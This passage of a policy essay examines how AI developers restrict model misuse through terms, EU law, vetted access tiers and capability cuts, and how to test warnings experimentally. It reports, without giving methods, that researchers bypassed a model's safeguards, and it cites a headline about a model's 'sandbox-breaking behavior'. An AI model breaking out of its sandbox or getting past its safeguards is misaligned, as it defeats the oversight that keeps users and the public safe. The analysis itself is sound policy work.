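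In February, California combined the Raines' case with similar lawsuits, twelve cases in all, before a judge in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen cases, and Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that the number could soon reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. In August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so OpenAI's defense probably remained untested in December 2026.

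OpenAI also faces plaintiffs who never agreed to its terms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states announced separate lawsuits against the company on October 14, 2026. A user's agreement with OpenAI can't waive a state's power to enforce its own laws.

### How stated limits move duties in the European Union

A developer's stated limits can change which company has to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, and to include any acceptable-use policy in that documentation. A company that builds on a model can then hardly say it didn't know about the limits.

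A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this works only if the developer clearly excludes both distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. If another company puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, with the provider's duties.

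Meta's terms for Llama 4 don't seem to exclude all use in the EU. They withhold a license for the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. But the restriction doesn't apply to people who use a product containing such a model.

Developers that restrict use can also lose an exemption. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, the license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and some information about the model. The guidelines rule out licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use, and those that restrict use once a product exceeds a set number of users. Llama would therefore not qualify because its license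 sets a limit of 700 million monthly users, and FLUX.1 [dev] would not qualify because its license is noncommercial.

It is less clear whether responsible AI licenses qualify for the exemption. The guidelines leave room for proportionate restrictions that address serious risks to safety, security or fundamental rights. A narrow ban on writing malware should be easier to defend than a long list of forbidden uses, some of which pose little serious danger. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a developer that relies on the exemption takes some risk.

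A company that changes an AI system's purpose to a high-risk use, such as hiring, can become its legal provider. The original provider would normally have to help the new one comply, unless it had clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the terms shifts work to the new provider. But the provider of a high-risk system must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if its terms forbid that misuse. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

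Disclaimers have less effect under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive to an injured person. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of an attack. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, and this exemption probably covers many volunteers who publish security tools.

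### Do developers have less reason to prevent misuse?

Terms shift liability most reliably between companies that have signed a contract. A model provider can require a business customer to reimburse it if the customer's users cause harm and the victims sue. This might reduce misuse if the customer is better able than the provider to prevent it. A bank that builds a chatbot for its staff, for example, knows who they are and can discipline them. The same clause is useless against an anonymous user with no money. In that case, the provider may be the only party that could have prevented the harm or paid for it.

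Since terms offer little protection against claims by outside victims, they shouldn't give a developer much reason to relax. The more important limits on its liability come from the law itself, as in *Cox*. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn’t Stop It* explains that liability for users' copyright infringement now depends on what a provider actively does, not on how good its compliance program is. McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* predicts even less weight for arguments that platforms must enforce their own terms.

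Justice Sotomayor raised the same concern in a separate opinion. Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright claims if, among other things, they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that the ruling made this offer obsolete, because providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability whatever they do about infringement.

*Cox* may also help by making providers more willing to monitor their services for misuse. If knowing about misuse were enough to make a provider liable, it might prefer not to look. The ruling reduces that risk in copyright cases, but it also gives providers less reason to act on what they find. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing how many repeat infringers internet providers warned and cut off before and after March 2026.

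Terms could also weaken a developer's incentives by persuading officials that stricter rules are unnecessary. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the effects of open models on equity and safety, Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable-use policy among its measures. Henderson and Lemley urge officials to be skeptical of such promises until a court has tested them, and would rather have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly and developers put more effort into technical safeguards.

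## Choosing restrictions for a model release and testing them

A developer preparing to release a model has to decide how to combine written terms with technical controls. The right combination depends mainly on who is likely to misuse the model and who will hold the copies. The decisions are easiest in this order:

1. Name the misuse. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to enforce. A reviewer can recognize "writing a working exploit (code that attacks a particular software flaw) for a system the user has no permission to test".
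2. Estimate who causes most of the harm: people who don't know the rule, people who are tempted, or people already committed to misuse.
3. Establish who will control the copies after release.
4. Choose a restriction that can affect that group under that form of release.
5. Decide who will enforce it, and check that they have the time and access to do so.
6. Choose the measure of success, and the result that would count as failure, before anyone sees the numbers.

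The early steps can rule out later options. For example, a company that mainly fears ransomware gangs would have to change the model or the form of release, because neither a warning nor a license is likely to stop them. The last step guards against results that are hard to judge, such as Fortra's claim of an 80% fall in unauthorized copies. The company never explained what it counted.

### Who controls the copy

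Two options lie between publishing the weights for anyone and hosting the model with the same safeguards for everyone. With a gated download, people give their details and accept the terms before they get the weights. With a vetted tier, the provider hosts the model but loosens the safeguards for customers it has checked.

| | Open weights | Gated download | Hosted model | Vetted tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
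| What a warning can do | Inform people who visit the download page | Inform each applicant before the download | Appear at the moment of a risky request | Remind approved users of the limits of their approval |
| What a license can do | Set conditions that later users may never see | The same, with a record of who accepted them | Little, since customers receive no copy | Little, for the same reason |
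| What an acceptable-use policy can do | Bind people only through the license | Bind named recipients, but not people they pass the file to | Give the provider a ground to refuse requests or close accounts | The same, with narrower rules for each kind of customer |
| What the developer can observe | Public copies and complaints | Who received the file, then only public copies and complaints | Requests and answers, if it keeps the data | Requests, the customer's identity and the stated purpose |
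| What the developer can revoke | Legal permission, if the license allows it | Legal permission and access to later versions | An account, or the whole model | The looser safeguards, without closing the account |

Gated access loses most of its value once one recipient shares the weights, as happened with the first Llama model. It suits a model that a few hundred researchers want better than one that millions of people want. A developer that releases open weights may lose an exemption under the EU's AI Act if it imposes broad use restrictions.

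Hosting a model lets its provider withdraw it from everyone at once, which a developer can't do with an open-weight model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The suspension also cut off every honest customer. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, less than three weeks later.

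### Many misusers, little harm

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a hosted model if it carried no warning. Of these, 700 are casual misusers who cause 10% of the harm, and the other 300 cause 90%. A warning turns away a third of the casual group, roughly the effect warnings had in the fake-website trials, and none of the other 300.

The warning stops 233 people, so the number of misusers falls by about 23%, but harm falls by only a third of 10%, or about 3%. The company could truthfully announce that it had cut misuse by almost a quarter, even though victims still suffered nearly all the harm.

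The general rule is to multiply each group's share of the harm by the fraction of the group that stops, then add up the results. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Fall in misusers | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23% | 3.3% |
| The warning stops only a sixth of the casual group | 12% | 1.7% |
| Half of those who stop switch to an equally harmful tool | 12% | 1.7% |
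| The casual group causes half of the harm | 23% | 17% |
| The warning also stops 5% of the other 300 | 25% | 7.8% |

In the last row, stopping 15 more people more than doubles the benefit, because each of the 300 causes 21 times as much harm as a casual misuser. A control that stopped 12 of the 300 would do more good than a warning that turned away 233 casual misusers.

Total harm would rise slightly if the warning led the 300 to hide their activity and they caused 4% more harm as a result.

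Warnings are more useful against misuses in which casual users do serious damage. Making sexual images of classmates may be one, because it takes little skill and a single image can badly hurt someone. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation for each misuse it named in the first step.

A brief warning can be worth showing even if it reduces misuse only slightly. If misuse of the model causes $10 million of harm a year, a 3.3% reduction would prevent about $330,000 of that harm. Showing the warning once to a million honest users, for five seconds each, would take about 1,400 hours of their time, or $70,000 at $50 an hour. Showing it on each of 250 working days would cost more than $17 million, and users would soon stop noticing it.

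### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic offers the same model with two sets of safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users. Organizations have to apply for Mythos, which costs the same as Fable, so access is restricted by the application rather than by price.

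According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. An honest user flagged by mistake therefore gets a worse answer but may still finish the job. All users lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides vetted security work into three tiers:

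| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

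Some of the conditions concern how customers protect their access, which Shellter's vetting did not cover. Organizations in the Red Team tier must attest that they use company-controlled devices, check their staff's backgrounds and replace access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would soon stop working. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

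These checks exclude some honest testers. Individuals can't get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Even an approved firm needs a second approval before it uses the program for clients.

Fable's safeguards affect far more people than the application process does. Anthropic sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin". With this margin, someone who finds a minor way around the classifier may only get answers to requests that were harmless anyway.

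The export restrictions followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Fable 5's biology safeguards were stricter still. At launch, they blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's tests, an August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, as Anthropic says it generally does, most of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

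People who use Fable 5.2 for cybersecurity and biology may face fewer interruptions. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong. We can't tell from that percentage how many legitimate requests the system still blocks.

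Anthropic also originally limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. The company defended technical enforcement as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but later apologized and made them visible.

Hiding the enforcement of a restriction is harder to defend than enforcing it. Users can't learn the rule from a limit they can't see, and honest users can't appeal a mistake they don't know about.

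### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI likewise limits some abilities to customers it has vetted. Applicants to its Daybreak program must identify themselves and explain their professional use, though OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these steps won't prevent all misuse. Users approved under Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI program for security work, must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and can't extend their access to their own customers.

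In August 2026, OpenAI gave some vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model designed to refuse fewer high-risk security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of, or at least run into, high refusal rates from leading models.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it through Daybreak. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

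In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past other safeguards. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This lets OpenAI restrict an account without banning it, although an honest user may not know why the model has become less helpful.

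Vetting gives AI companies power that warnings do not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that waits two months for approval may lose business to one approved sooner, even if neither would misuse the model.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on account checks for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it intended to publish the weights, so it limited what the model could do instead of only forbidding certain uses. K3.1 Pro had become better at exploiting software flaws as its training expanded, although Moonshot had not meant to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and receives rewards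 for success (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both from the training of the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions of the model with and without the cuts. Each version received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the results were:

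| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

This is better evidence than any license study offers, because it compares the same model with and without the restriction. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far more capable than K3, and an attacker often needs only one success. If an attacker had an independent 81% chance of success with each flaw, trying two would give about a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with about 99% without the cuts.

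Displacement weakens the effect further. Someone who finds K3.1 Pro disappointing can use DeepSeek's model, which did slightly better on the same test.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open model from extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is too generous, because the closed models come with monitoring and refusals that a downloaded model's user can avoid. DeepSeek's open model is a better benchmark, because attackers could already download it. The cuts mattered by that standard, since they lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it.

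Defenders, including people who check old code that rarely gets a security review, lose the same ability as attackers. Ordinary programmers seem to lose less. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, but this doesn't show what it would have scored without the cuts.

Cutting the data reduces Moonshot's reliance on refusals. TechInformed reports that government testers found the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Moonshot can't correct a mistake in copies people have already downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute calls the misuse risk from increasingly capable open models "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder.

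### Testing a warning on a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can test a warning experimentally because it controls who sees the warning and can observe what they ask for afterward. It could randomly assign users to see no notice, a neutral notice with the same buttons and pause as the warning, or the warning itself. Comparing the warning with the neutral notice would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the interruption, which the fake-website trials could not do. All three groups would keep the same technical safeguards, so nobody would get a dangerous answer because of the experiment.

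The provider should assign users rather than requests to test groups, and count users in the results, because one persistent user could otherwise outweigh hundreds of others. A suitable measure is the share of users who make at least one forbidden request in a month, including requests the model refuses.

Suppose this share is 1.0% without the warning, and the provider wants to be able to detect a fall to 0.8%. The usual formula for the number of users in each group is:

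n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The calculation is:

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.002² ≈ 35,000

The number changes quickly with the size of the effect and the rarity of the misuse:

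| Users who break the rule without the warning | With the warning | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.67% | 11,700 |
| 1.0% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 1.0% | 0.95% | 606,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

A large provider could easily find 35,000 users for each group. Measuring harm is harder, because the trial counts misusers, and a 20% fall in their number may help victims very little. The group without a warning would contain about 350 misusers, of whom 105 would be committed if the share were 30%, as in the invented example. A warning that stopped 5% of these would stop about five people, far too few to detect, even though those five could have done more harm than all the casual users who quit. Reviewers should therefore grade the seriousness of each violation, and the provider should not treat a successful trial as proof that serious harm has fallen.

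The provider could instead show the warning only after a user's first confirmed violation and measure how many users try again. If 30% try again without the warning and 24% do with it, the test needs only about 850 violators per group. Finding those 1,700 violators would still take about 170,000 users if 1% of users commit a violation, but almost no honest users would see the warning.

### False flags and users who leave

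Automated detection makes a real effect look smaller because it also flags some innocent users. Suppose a warning cuts the share of users who break the rule from 1% to 0.8%, a fall of 20%, and the software flags 90% of violators and 1% of everyone else. It flags 1.89% of all users without the warning, more than half of them innocent, and 1.71% with it. The fall in flagged users is only about 9%, and detecting it would take about 88,000 users per group, instead of 35,000 with perfect detection.

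Human reviewers can remove many of these false flags if they check flagged conversations without knowing which group the user was in. They should also check a random sample of unflagged conversations, because a warning may lead people to disguise their requests. If the software caught 90% of violators in the unwarned group but only 72% in an equally large warned group, it would catch 20% fewer in the warned group even if the warning had deterred nobody.

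Users who move to another service are a bigger problem, since the provider can see only that they stopped asking. It can still compare how many users in each group leave. If the warned group has fewer violators but more closed or idle accounts, part of the improvement may come from violators moving elsewhere. Finding out where they went would require surveys or cooperation with other providers, and sharing records about suspected users would raise privacy problems.

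The provider should also measure how much the warning hinders honest users. It can count how many of them give up on a task after seeing the warning, and ask a sample of them why. It should run the trial for several months, because an effect that appears in the first week may fade.

### Why the same test fails for downloaded weights

A developer of an open-weight model could show a warning to a random half of the visitors to its download page and compare how many people in each group download the model. This would measure interest in the model rather than misuse, because the developer can't see what either group does afterward. The groups also wouldn't stay separate, since a person who saw no warning can pass the model to someone who did, and anyone can repost it.

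The fingerprints and watermarks that McDuff and colleagues propose could supply part of the missing measurement. For a gated download, a developer could give each recipient a copy with a different fingerprint. The developer could then trace a leaked copy to its recipient, much as a shared expiry time helped trace the Shellter leak. This would work only if the fingerprint survived changes to the model.

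These tools might also help publishers compare licenses. The generator that McDuff and colleagues studied gives each license a unique identifier and keeps a permanent record of its clauses. An organization that publishes dozens of similar models could randomly assign each model one of two license texts and see which text more people keep when they share adapted versions. With fingerprints, it could also include copies that had lost their license. The comparison would still measure whether the rules reached people, not whether people followed them, which the organization could judge only from visible misuse.

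Public reporting would reveal some of that misuse and could especially help small developers, who lack the staff to search for it themselves. But the number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because a license that tells people where to complain could produce more reports even while misuse was falling.
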